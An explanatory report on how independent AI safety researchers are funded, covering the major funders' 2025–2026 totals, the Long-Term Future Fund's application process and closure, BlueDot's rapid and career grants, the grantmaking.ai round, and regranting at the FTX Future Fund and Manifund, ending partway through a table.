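# Funding for independent AI safety projects: small grants, regranting and retroactive payment

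## Independent AI safety work and who pays for it

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Most people in the field work for an AI company, a university, a government body or an established nonprofit. Independent researchers have no such employer and usually live on grants. The same is largely true of small projects, where two or three people want to build something but no organization yet exists that could pay them.

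Independent AI safety work takes many forms. Some independents run experiments on language models or do mathematics about how an ideal agent would behave. Others write software for other researchers, draft policy proposals, teach courses or explain the subject to the public. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of the field's funders, gives an example of the scale of funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, divided $132,000 in its first round among eight of more than 100 applicants, or about $16,500 each.

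AI companies do plenty of safety research, but mostly with their own staff. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research in-house because the work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. Some corporate money does go to outside work. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert labor, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026, but according to Manifund the awards go to the researcher's institution, which may be a university, a nonprofit or a small startup. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, set up a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding it down.

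Academic funding has a similar condition. AI Forge, a program of two American government research funders, offers about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control, and only US universities may apply. Philanthropic grants often go through universities too. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes $412,500 over two years for a team under two professors. A university already has a payroll, an accounts office and someone accountable for the money, while a person working alone has to find all three elsewhere. The few eligibility rules described here all require an institution, though they may not be representative.

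### Effective altruism and the vocabulary of grants

That leaves philanthropy, which in this field comes largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement influenced by the philosopher Peter Singer. Its members try to direct money and working hours to where they do the most good, and many have concluded that risks from advanced AI are among the top priorities, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. The largest EA funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. KSL reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving has given more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014. Other donors are joining, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million in 2025 from sources other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

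Four terms come up constantly when these funders talk about their work.

A *grant* is money given for a stated purpose. The recipient does not repay it, and the funder gets no ownership in return. A fund might pay a programmer $40,000 to build a tool for inspecting neural networks and ask for a report at the end.

*Runway* is how long a person or project can continue on the money they have. If the programmer spends $5,000 a month, $40,000 is eight months of runway.

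The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a second fund would have paid the programmer the same $40,000 a week later. The first fund's grant then changed very little about the tool, and its main effect was to leave the second fund with $40,000 to give somebody else.

The *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a fund will make a grant. For example, a fund with $150,000 and ten applications for $50,000 each can pay for only the three with the highest expected value per dollar, so the third sets the bar. With twice the money, the fund could pay for six, and the bar would drop to the sixth. A rejection may therefore mean only that the budget ran out. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new program under Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received funding.

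### The funders and their sizes

The totals in the table below come from the edition of the bulletin that Manifund updated on November 1, 2026. They cover only AI safety, as far as Manifund could separate it out. The averages in the last column are the totals divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Ways to apply | Grant sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Calls on set topics; mostly its own search | $12,000 to $160M |
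| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None for AI safety | Not published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open | Not published |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Email, mostly unanswered | $100,000 to $15M |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | None | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open | Average $390,000 in 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 (began 2026) | $45M | Open | Not published |
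| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | None | Average about $100,000 for grants made through Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Occasional calls, none open | Up to $1M in its latest joint call |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Open | $100 to $200,000 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | about $10M | Open | Not published |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open | Up to $500,000 |
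| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Open | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 |

Manifund itself appears near the bottom of the table. It has some interest in where applicants go. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund has no application form, and people who want money from it are told to consider posting a proposal on Manifund. But Manifund has no obvious interest in misstating a larger funder's total. It warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

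The Coefficient figure matters most because it makes up over 70% of the 2025 column. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, $324.3 million from one devoted to AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The two totals cover different things, and neither is plainly wrong. The catastrophic risks fund may include grants outside AI, and the public lists leave out some large AI grants. A fair estimate seems to be between $350 million and $410 million.

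Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to this work in 2026, including $352 million in August. Some of these commitments cover more than one year of spending. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

The 2026 figures further down the table are less certain. By Manifund's count, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, though OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) mentions a $50 million fund for community nonprofits that it launched that year. The $250 million listed for the Foundation in 2026 is extrapolated from $130 million of grants that it said in June it was finalizing, and by November it had published no list of them. For Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises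 wealthy donors, a summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million by doubling a half-year's growth. The November edition lists $200 million, from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million after the fund published its actual recommendations.

Even allowing for large errors in the table's estimates, only a small share of the funding appears to be available to independent researchers. The listed funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Funders with a general application open to anyone account for about $142 million of that, or one dollar in thirteen, and much of this money goes to organizations. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, the three that publish grant sizes suited to one person's salary, expect to give about $23 million, a little over 1% of the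 total. That is three times what they gave in 2025, but part of the increase comes from Coefficient handing its program for people changing careers to BlueDot in September. By comparison, FAR.AI, an established institute, reported more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

This split is partly due to staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on its impact. A $30,000 grant can take nearly as much reading and checking as one a hundred times larger. Coefficient Giving's recent reforms, which reduced sign-offs and shortened investigations, have coincided with bigger grants. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

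### From the first small funds to the money of 2026

Small grants for independent AI safety work are only slightly older than the organizations that now far exceed them in size. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over the next nine years became a common first funder for individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found Skype.

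Funding rose sharply in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the best-known donor in effective altruism, financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February and gave money away quickly, some of it through individuals with their own budgets. FTX went bankrupt in November. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and people who had planned a year around its promises did not get the money. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* describes the damage to effective altruism's credibility as serious.

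In the years after the crash, funding shrank for the smallest grants but held up at some larger funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave roughly the same amount each year, with $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Coefficient doubled its AI giving between 2024 and 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5 million to $6 million annually, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. It closed in August 2026, and its successor started with about $0.9 million. New small funders partly filled the gap, with Manifund appearing in 2023 and BlueDot's grant programs operating at scale in 2026.

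The prospect of money from people made rich by the AI companies changed the mood in 2026. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that this wealth would add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calls her sums napkin math. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders owned 13% of a $900 billion company and had pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion. Anthropic's employees, whose gifts of shares the company matches, added perhaps $60 billion. The total is $370 billion, and if the holders spend a tenth of it each year, they spend $37 billion. The upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and the rate rises to 15%, which gives $111 billion, or roughly $100 billion.

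The estimate of the assets has held up. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders owned a smaller share of the company than Ransohoff assumed. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each holds somewhat more than $20 billion, or around 9% of the company together. But the company was worth more than Ransohoff assumed, so the founders' pledge came to $112 billion at the offering price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds a source that did not exist in May, a company fund holding 5% of the shares. At the closing price on November 23, that fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth about $144 billion, not including the founders' pledge. All of this money is in one volatile stock, which had fallen below its offering price by the next day.

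The rate of spending is the weaker assumption. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose owners decide later where the money goes) pay out 20% to 25%. One of the speakers in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year. The two rates are not quite comparable, because hers applies to money already meant for charity and his to the giving of the wealthy in general. Still, at 1.5% the $370 billion would produce under $6 billion a year, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of their wealth these donors give away each year.

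Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as revocable and not legally binding, Canelakes reports. Founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year after the listing, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. No one has earmarked most of this money for AI safety. Anthropic's examples of what its new fund might do include large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular populations and help for workers displaced by AI.

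Funders are nonetheless acting on the expectation. Coefficient Giving says it is enlarging the field now partly because organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use later donors' money. A skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum worries in *What if the third wave is a puddle* that these preparations may outgrow the money that arrives, and compares the mood to a bubble. If 1% of Ransohoff's lower figure reached independent researchers, they would receive $370 million a year, some sixteen times what the three small-grant funds expect to give in 2026. Without any new money, they would have roughly those three funds and whatever grants the larger funds have the staff to consider.

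Even with more money, funders would still have to decide who judges the work and when. The judge could be a fund's staff, one trusted person with a budget, a panel whose scores are combined by a formula, or investors with their own money at stake. If the decision comes before the work begins, the judge has only a proposal and a CV to go on, and the funder loses the grant if nothing comes of the project. Waiting lets the judge read the finished paper, but by then the researcher has already paid six months' rent out of savings, or someone else has put up the money and risked losing it.

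## How a fund with open applications decides

Many independent researchers first seek money from an open-application fund. Such a fund collects donations, lets anyone apply, and has a handful of managers decide which projects to support before the work begins. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked this way from 2017 until August 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking program that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Donors of any size could give to it, though Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Its managers publicly explained many of their decisions, so most of the steps from application to reply are known.

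### From the form to the reply

Suppose a programmer in early 2023 wants $40,000 to spend eight months building a tool for inspecting neural networks. The programmer describes the plan, attaches a budget, gives any deadline and chooses whether the fund may publish the grant.

The fund first reads each application quickly and rejects some without a full evaluation. This desk rejection was probably the most common outcome. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, reported 34 grants and an acceptance rate of 54%, not counting desk rejections, which means the fund fully evaluated about 63 applications. It was receiving around 35 applications a month, or 175 to 210 over the period, so it seems to have desk-rejected about two thirds of them. This estimate is rough because some applications were still awaiting an answer when the period ended.

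The chair passes a surviving application to one of the managers. In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, five of them temporary guests, who generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund on top of other jobs. At those hours, nine people could have spent between 1.6 and 5.3 hours on each of the 878 applications that arrived in the year to March 2023. The fund wanted managers who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were judging. For most applications, one manager did the whole evaluation and the chair then reviewed it.

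In that time a manager could learn more about the applicant than about the research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues describe several such decisions in *July 2021*. A doctoral student in economics received $11,440 for research assistants. The manager mainly wanted to help the career of someone whose references ranked him among the most promising economists in effective altruism. Another applicant wanted $1,571 for a summer school. The head of EA Funds had met and liked him, and because the sum was so small, the manager let the applicant judge whether the course was useful. Joe Collman, who had already received two grants for work on AI alignment, got an interview. The manager liked his ideas but was uneasy about how little he had finished after several years. The manager awarded him another $35,000 and said he would give concrete output more weight next time.

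Managers did not always check larger grants more thoroughly. In the second half of 2021, according to Bergal and colleagues, one manager approved $45,000 for a nine-month research apprenticeship, relying on the mentor and admitting that he had little information on the apprentice. Another approved $250,000 for an undergraduate degree in biology after getting a good reference, talking with the student and checking a university ranking. She also worried that money for degrees was unusually likely to attract people who pretend to be interested in a cause.

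Managers sometimes backed research they doubted or could not follow. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's work on the motives that AI systems acquire in training. Habryka disagreed with much of Turner's direction, but Turner had found more there than he expected anyone to. Habryka also recommended $100,000 for two years of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on learning agents. He had found nobody who could explain the work to him simply, but good references and her contributions to other discussions persuaded him.

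There is a sensible argument for judging people by their track record, since a part-time manager can check one in an afternoon but has no way to check a new theory. This approach is much less help to a programmer who has no record and knows nobody in the field. One former manager said in 2023 that this was part of a wider problem, that money moved mainly within existing social circles with little supervision, and that this was partly why they had decided not to return.

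Once the evidence is in, the manager rates the application, and the rating has to meet the funding bar. Managers made little use of formal calculation. One guessed that the team wrote explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made such estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers or websites, but mostly applied rough rules of thumb to individual applications. A more direct method was to compare an application with a "breakeven" grant, one that only just deserved funding.

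If the breakeven grant costs $16,000, the programmer's $40,000 grant costs two and a half times as much. To avoid fractions, the manager doubles both sides and asks whether two projects like the programmer's would do more good than five like the breakeven one. If they would, the application passes. The method is quick and takes cost into account, but the result depends on which breakeven grant the manager has in mind, and this may differ between managers.

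The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, when funding for the field shrank. By the managers' own ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. The fund could have rejected our programmer's application in January 2023 even if it would have accepted the same application a year earlier.

If the application passes, the manager decides how much to grant. A common starting point was 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same place. For someone who could earn $150,000 a year, that comes to $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for eight months. The managers hoped to pay enough for people to leave industry without attracting applicants who expected easy money. But they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. So the programmer would probably get the $40,000, while an equally good colleague who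 asked for $70,000 might get all of it. The chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

Even a successful application could be delayed if the fund ran short of money. In the spring of 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month, and by July 3 it had just under $1 million left. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar while it raised more.

### From rounds to rolling applications

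Until 2021 the fund ran three rounds a year, each of which drew about 50 applications and paid out around $450,000. Managers could set aside a few busy weeks to compare all the applications in a round. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021. Bergal and colleagues record that by the summer the fund was accepting applications at any time. She thought the change greatly improved the grants, because it brought in projects that could not wait for a deadline and had no other funder.

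It also brought in far more applications.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3M | 16% |
| Second half of 2021 | Roughly 175 to 210 | 34 | $2.1M | Roughly 16% to 19% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1M | 30% |

The success rate for 2021 uses the monthly average of applications and includes desk rejections, to make it comparable with the other two rates. Applicants in 2022 were nearly twice as likely to be funded as applicants in 2020, although there were four times as many of them. The most likely reason is that the fund had more money. Bergal and colleagues mention two large grants to the fund at the end of 2021, which they had sought so they could fund every application above the bar.

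The LTFF made more than 820 grants in total, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Manifund counts 700 of them in the public database, worth $30.6 million, so over 120 grants worth nearly $5 million are missing. Some are missing because the fund made public reports optional in 2021. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the recipients of 52 grants, worth $1.41 million, asked to be left out of the reports. Manifund's range of $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 is also well below the $9.1 million the fund granted in its busiest twelve months.

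In 2025 the fund dropped to 20 grants totaling $1.2 million. When it closed the following August, it still had about $3.7 million, enough for three years of spending at the 2025 rate. Some of that money may have arrived late, but with that much left and applicants waiting, the fund was probably limited by something other than money.

### Waiting for an answer

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. Bergal calculated in 2023 that the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. She warned that this figure was unstable, but a mean so far above the median suggests that some applicants waited a very long time.

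One person applied at the end of April 2023 and received no notice or rejection, nor a reply to two emails. After four months, the applicant asked publicly whether the application was on hold. A manager apologized for the delay and for missing the emails, and said the applicant should have just received an explanation. Another reader knew an applicant who had never heard that the fund was putting grants on hold.

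Bergal took a fair share of the blame for the delays, but she also thought the arrangement was badly suited to the load. Managers with demanding jobs elsewhere found it hard to work regular hours, and nobody had the authority to make them. Rolling applications made this worse by replacing three busy periods a year with a separate deadline for every urgent case. Managers kept leaving to concentrate on their main work, and newer managers needed more of the chair's time for each application. FTX's collapse then sent more applicants to the fund just as each decision became harder, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee.

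The managers responded partly by lowering expectations. For a time, the form said that the fund might or might not reply to urgent requests in time. Bergal decided this was too weak and changed it to say that the fund was low on capacity and that applicants with urgent requests should also try other funders. She also listed possible remedies, including hiring a full-time chair, returning to rounds and splitting the fund into independent regrantors. The former manager who had complained about social circles wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

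If the earlier estimate of hours is about right, an application took an afternoon to evaluate but spent nearly all of the month before a decision waiting in a queue.

### Why the fund closed

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, explained why it was closing in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programs, and people with billions to give away wanted advice on how to spend the money. Parikh thought the field needed people who notice and act on important ideas that others overlook more than it needed extra hours of evaluation.

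He thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that kind of judgment, because grantmakers spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. The LTFF used part-time managers for this reason. But good practitioners have other work to do, and by 2026 several of the managers preferred that work to grantmaking. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders jointly allocate their money.

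Parikh's other reason was friction with CEA. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, carried legal or reputational risk for the organization. These grants took disproportionate time, and he found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could manage. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, though not one he wanted to make himself.

He spoke only for himself and said other managers might disagree with parts of what he wrote. He did not discuss the slow replies or the fall in grants. His remark about CEA may explain some of that fall, since managers presumably make fewer grants of a kind they expect trouble with.

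The managers chose to close the fund rather than hand its name to new people, because they thought its record came from particular people's judgment. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor. Applicants who had agreed to let the LTFF share their forms did not have to apply again.

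### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026 with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh advises him. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000, with few grants above $300,000. The fund takes applications at any time from individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project. It no longer covers biosecurity or nuclear risk except where they overlap with AI.

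Like Coefficient Giving, Lundin wants the field to have more organizations ready before the expected new money arrives. Large funders mostly support groups that already exist, so someone else has to fund the months before a group exists. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project runs. He expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few successes to make up for the rest.

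The critics of 2023 had asked for a full-time head, but Parikh thinks that arrangement produces shallower judgment. Both views could be right. Someone who reads applications all week will answer them sooner, but a working researcher may be quicker to see the value of an odd idea. The prompt answer probably matters more to a person waiting to hear about eight months' salary. The LTFF's managers had also often relied on references and track records, which a full-time grantmaker can check as well as a researcher can.

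So far there is little to judge the new fund by. It promised quarterly reports on its grants and response times, and invited people to judge it by them. The first is due before the end of 2026. On November 1, Manifund found no report, and no grants from the fund in the public database. The database had no third-quarter grants from any of the EA Funds either, so the fund may have made grants that were not public. Its stated response time is six to eight weeks, but the application form currently warns that replies are taking longer. Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists the fund but does not recommend it, because the organization has not yet evaluated it.

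### BlueDot: small grants in days

BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses on AI safety, has become the busiest small grantmaker in the field. By November 1, 2026, it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026. The average of about $7,200 per grant is misleading because it combines two very different programs.

Rapid Grants are the smaller kind. Applicants spend about 15 minutes on the form, and according to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* they get a decision in five days on average. The limit is $20,000, but the 1,181 grants made by November 1 totaled $3.5 million and averaged just under $3,000. The money can pay for computing, travel, an event or a person's time. Recipients get it in one payment and send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

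The program began on an even smaller scale. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes its first 77 grants, which averaged about $650 and went mostly to people on BlueDot's courses who needed computing for safety experiments. Anyone may now apply, except in some countries, including India and China. But BlueDot tells applicants that current and former course participants and active members of the community have a better chance. Someone who has watched an applicant work through a course for several weeks already knows much of what the LTFF's managers tried to learn from references, but has only the 15-minute form to judge an equally able stranger.

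BlueDot's Career Transition Grants pay people to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. They range from $20,000 to $200,000, and the 95 awarded by November 1 averaged about $59,500. BlueDot asks applicants for work samples, milestones, a budget and an account of how their work could reduce catastrophic risk. Staff may then contact a reference or an outside expert, and they interview selected applicants. Manifund gives the average decision time as 12 days.

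BlueDot's counterfactual test is fairly mild. According to its *Career Transition Grants*, applicants need only show that a grant would let them start sooner, work full-time or try something more ambitious, not that they would be stuck without it. BlueDot is willing to fund a grant that brings a career change forward by three months, although this achieves less than a grant that makes the change possible. Recipients send brief weekly updates and discuss their progress with a contact at BlueDot, who may suggest narrowing or changing the plan. If they find a full-time job, they return the unspent money.

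BlueDot has also taken over a similar program of career-transition grants from Coefficient Giving, its largest known backer. Coefficient had aimed to review proposals within six weeks. From May 2026 they evaluated applications together, with Coefficient making the final decisions, and in September Coefficient handed over the program with a grant to support it. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* puts the older program's grants at $6.7 million for 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year. BlueDot awarded $5.65 million in career grants between May and November 2026. If those figures cover the same kind of grant, funding for people changing careers has grown substantially and also moves faster.

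Later in November, BlueDot's *Grants* listed about $11.9 million across 1,473 grants, including 19 to new projects and 11 to journalists and other creators. The number of career grants had fallen from 95 to 84. BlueDot does not explain the drop, but it may have moved some of those grants into the newer programs.

### The grantmaking.ai round

The grantmaking.ai round of July 2026 made its decisions quickly and publicly. Anton Makiievskyi funded it with $1 million. *We're building grantmaking.ai* explains that the organizers wanted to decide within weeks on grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* notes that individuals could apply without a legal entity. Manifund handled the payments.

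The reviewers were Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research consultancy Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS research training program; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who also makes grants through Manifund. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* promised a priority review to anyone who applied by July 13 and aimed for decisions by July 28. Most of each application was public, and anyone could comment. To encourage good comments, the organizers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give out as grants.

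The 33 funded projects received an average of $30,303, and 5.7% of the 581 applicants succeeded. Reviewers screened out 143 applications, which left 438. If only one person read each of those, the three reviewers had 146 each, or about ten a day between the priority deadline and the target date. They may well have started earlier, but some applications probably had more than one reader, and all three reviewers had other work.

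Public comments can make up for some of this. A stranger may know that someone has already tried the idea, or that the applicant's last project went well. But one reader of the launch announcement warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on familiar names, and suggested collecting reviewers' views privately before the discussion began. The organizers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

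The reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but 58 of those got nothing. At the average grant size, funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million. The organizers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on August 14, they said they had many ideas but that plans would take time, and by November 1 they had not announced a second round.

### What speed costs in scrutiny

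The figures for BlueDot below run to November 1, 2026. The LTFF's response time is the median for January 2022 to April 2023, a slightly longer period than its grant figures cover.

| Program | Grants | Mean grant | Success rate | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, year to March 2023 | 263 | $34,600 | 30% | 29 days (median) |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 1,181 | $2,960 | Not published | 5 days (average) |
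| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 95 | $59,500 | Not published | 12 days (average) |
| grantmaking.ai | 33 | $30,300 | 5.7% | About two weeks (target) |

A fund can decide faster without being less careful. BlueDot's career grants are larger than the LTFF's were, and it interviews selected applicants, yet on average it answers in less than half the LTFF's median time. This is probably because BlueDot has staff whose job is to answer applicants.

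Rapid Grants involve less checking. In the second half of October BlueDot was making about six grants a day, which leaves little time to check references. Light checking is probably the right choice for grants this small. If an hour of staff time costs $100, three hours of checking adds 10% to the cost of a $3,000 grant and 0.5% to the cost of a $60,000 one. To recover that 10%, the checks would have to prevent about one wasted grant in every ten. The calculation changes if a project could do harm, for example by publishing something dangerous, because the possible loss is then much larger than the grant.

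The grantmaking.ai round is harder to defend on these grounds, since its grants were about as large as the LTFF's and its reviewers had more to read in less time. Its low success rate also meant that applicants put in more time for each grant awarded. If each application took three hours, applicants together spent about 53 hours per grant, compared with 10 hours at the LTFF's 30% success rate.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for BlueDot because it doesn't publish how many people apply. A five-day decision could mean that staff reject most applicants after a quick look, or that they approve nearly everyone who has taken a course.

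## How regranting works

A fund can also let people outside it choose projects. In regranting, selected individuals, called regrantors, each get a budget of a donor's money to grant at their own discretion. Most regrantors have another job, often in AI safety. The programmer who wants $40,000 for a tool has to convince only one regrantor, and one who already knows the programmer's work may offer the money before the programmer applies.

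### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund was the first to try regranting on a large scale. In February 2022 it invited 21 people to take part, typically with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend over about six months (FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*). In early April the program grew to more than 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000 (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). At least 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund set aside over $100 million for the trial.

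The fund's rule was to approve whatever a regrantor proposed unless its staff found a reason to refuse. They checked proposals for possible harm, conflicts of interest, bad effects on the community and anything incompatible with the fund's charitable status. They were also less willing to fund organizations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted new projects. They usually answered within 72 hours.

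One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. Leach also had an offer from a law firm, which would not wait for an answer. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he chose biosecurity.

Regrantors found and vetted projects themselves. The fund paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants, and paid them more if it later backed a project they had started. Regrantors who spent their budget well could get another.

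By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, including 60 in AI worth $11 million. Most were small, but 11 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, about three quarters of the money. Over half the regrantors had made no grants, though most had joined only about ten weeks earlier.

It is unclear how much more they gave before FTX collapsed in November. Manifund later put the total at about $100 million, but the fund had set aside roughly that amount, so the figure may be the budget rather than the amount spent.

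The Future Fund's staff preferred regranting to the open call they ran the same spring, in which they funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar, not counting the regrantors' own hours. The staff also thought the regrants were about as good as the fund's other grants. They planned a more systematic review for October, a month before the bankruptcy, so the published evidence is mostly their early impressions. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with their career plans.

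### From a donor's pool to a paid grant

Manifund revived the model in the summer of 2023 with much less money. It said at the launch that an anonymous donor had given $1.5 million and that smaller grants from EA funders brought the pool to about $2 million. It started with 14 regrantors, each with a budget between $50,000 and $400,000. The donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000.

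Donors can support the whole program, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate someone new. Each budget appears as a balance on the regrantor's public page. The regrantor can give it away but cannot withdraw it.

Suppose a regrantor hears about our programmer from a colleague, or sees a proposal the programmer posted on Manifund's website. The regrantor asks some questions, decides to give $20,000 and publishes the reasons along with the amount and both names. Other regrantors can read this and add money from their own budgets. Manifund's staff then check that the project is legitimate, legal and compatible with the charity's mission, which rules out donations to political campaigns, for example. If it passes, they credit the programmer's Manifund account, and the programmer withdraws the money. In 2023 Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first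 conversation. By 2025 it could pay within a week of a regrantor's recommendation when necessary.

The staff can veto a grant on legal or charitable grounds, but they do not have to agree that the tool is worth $20,000. The donor's main control is choosing whose budget to increase next time. The Future Fund's staff could also refuse a legal grant because it might do harm. Manifund's regrantors may fund any cause, and their recent grants include $8,000 for videos about free speech in Britain and $20,000 for a YouTube channel on the study of progress.

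For 2025, Manifund announced ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000 from a pool that was then $2.25 million. They included researchers at Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Manifund wanted people who could judge projects well, had time to look for them and had contacts that other funders lacked. It mostly avoided people who already had easy access to grant money. Regrantors who make good grants can receive more money to grant, much as they could at the Future Fund.

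The Future Fund did not publish the names of its regrantors. Manifund names all of its own, so donors can check the regrantors' records and other funders can see why they backed someone. But this also means everyone knows whom to lobby, and an applicant's finances may turn up in a web search. At the launch, Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

### Where $5.1 million went

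Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The grants are worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project. In the most recent cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors gave $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget.

That cycle's 146 grants averaged about $13,600, but half were for roughly $6,000 or less. Ryan Kidd of the MATS program, for example, made 38 grants totaling about $215,000, many for travel or small research costs. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave nearly that much to a single organization. The table shows the eight projects that received the most.

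| Project | Regrantors | Amount | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on the transition to superintelligent AI | 5 | $365,000 | 18% |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | 1 | $150,000 | 8% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | 4 | $135,000 | 7% |
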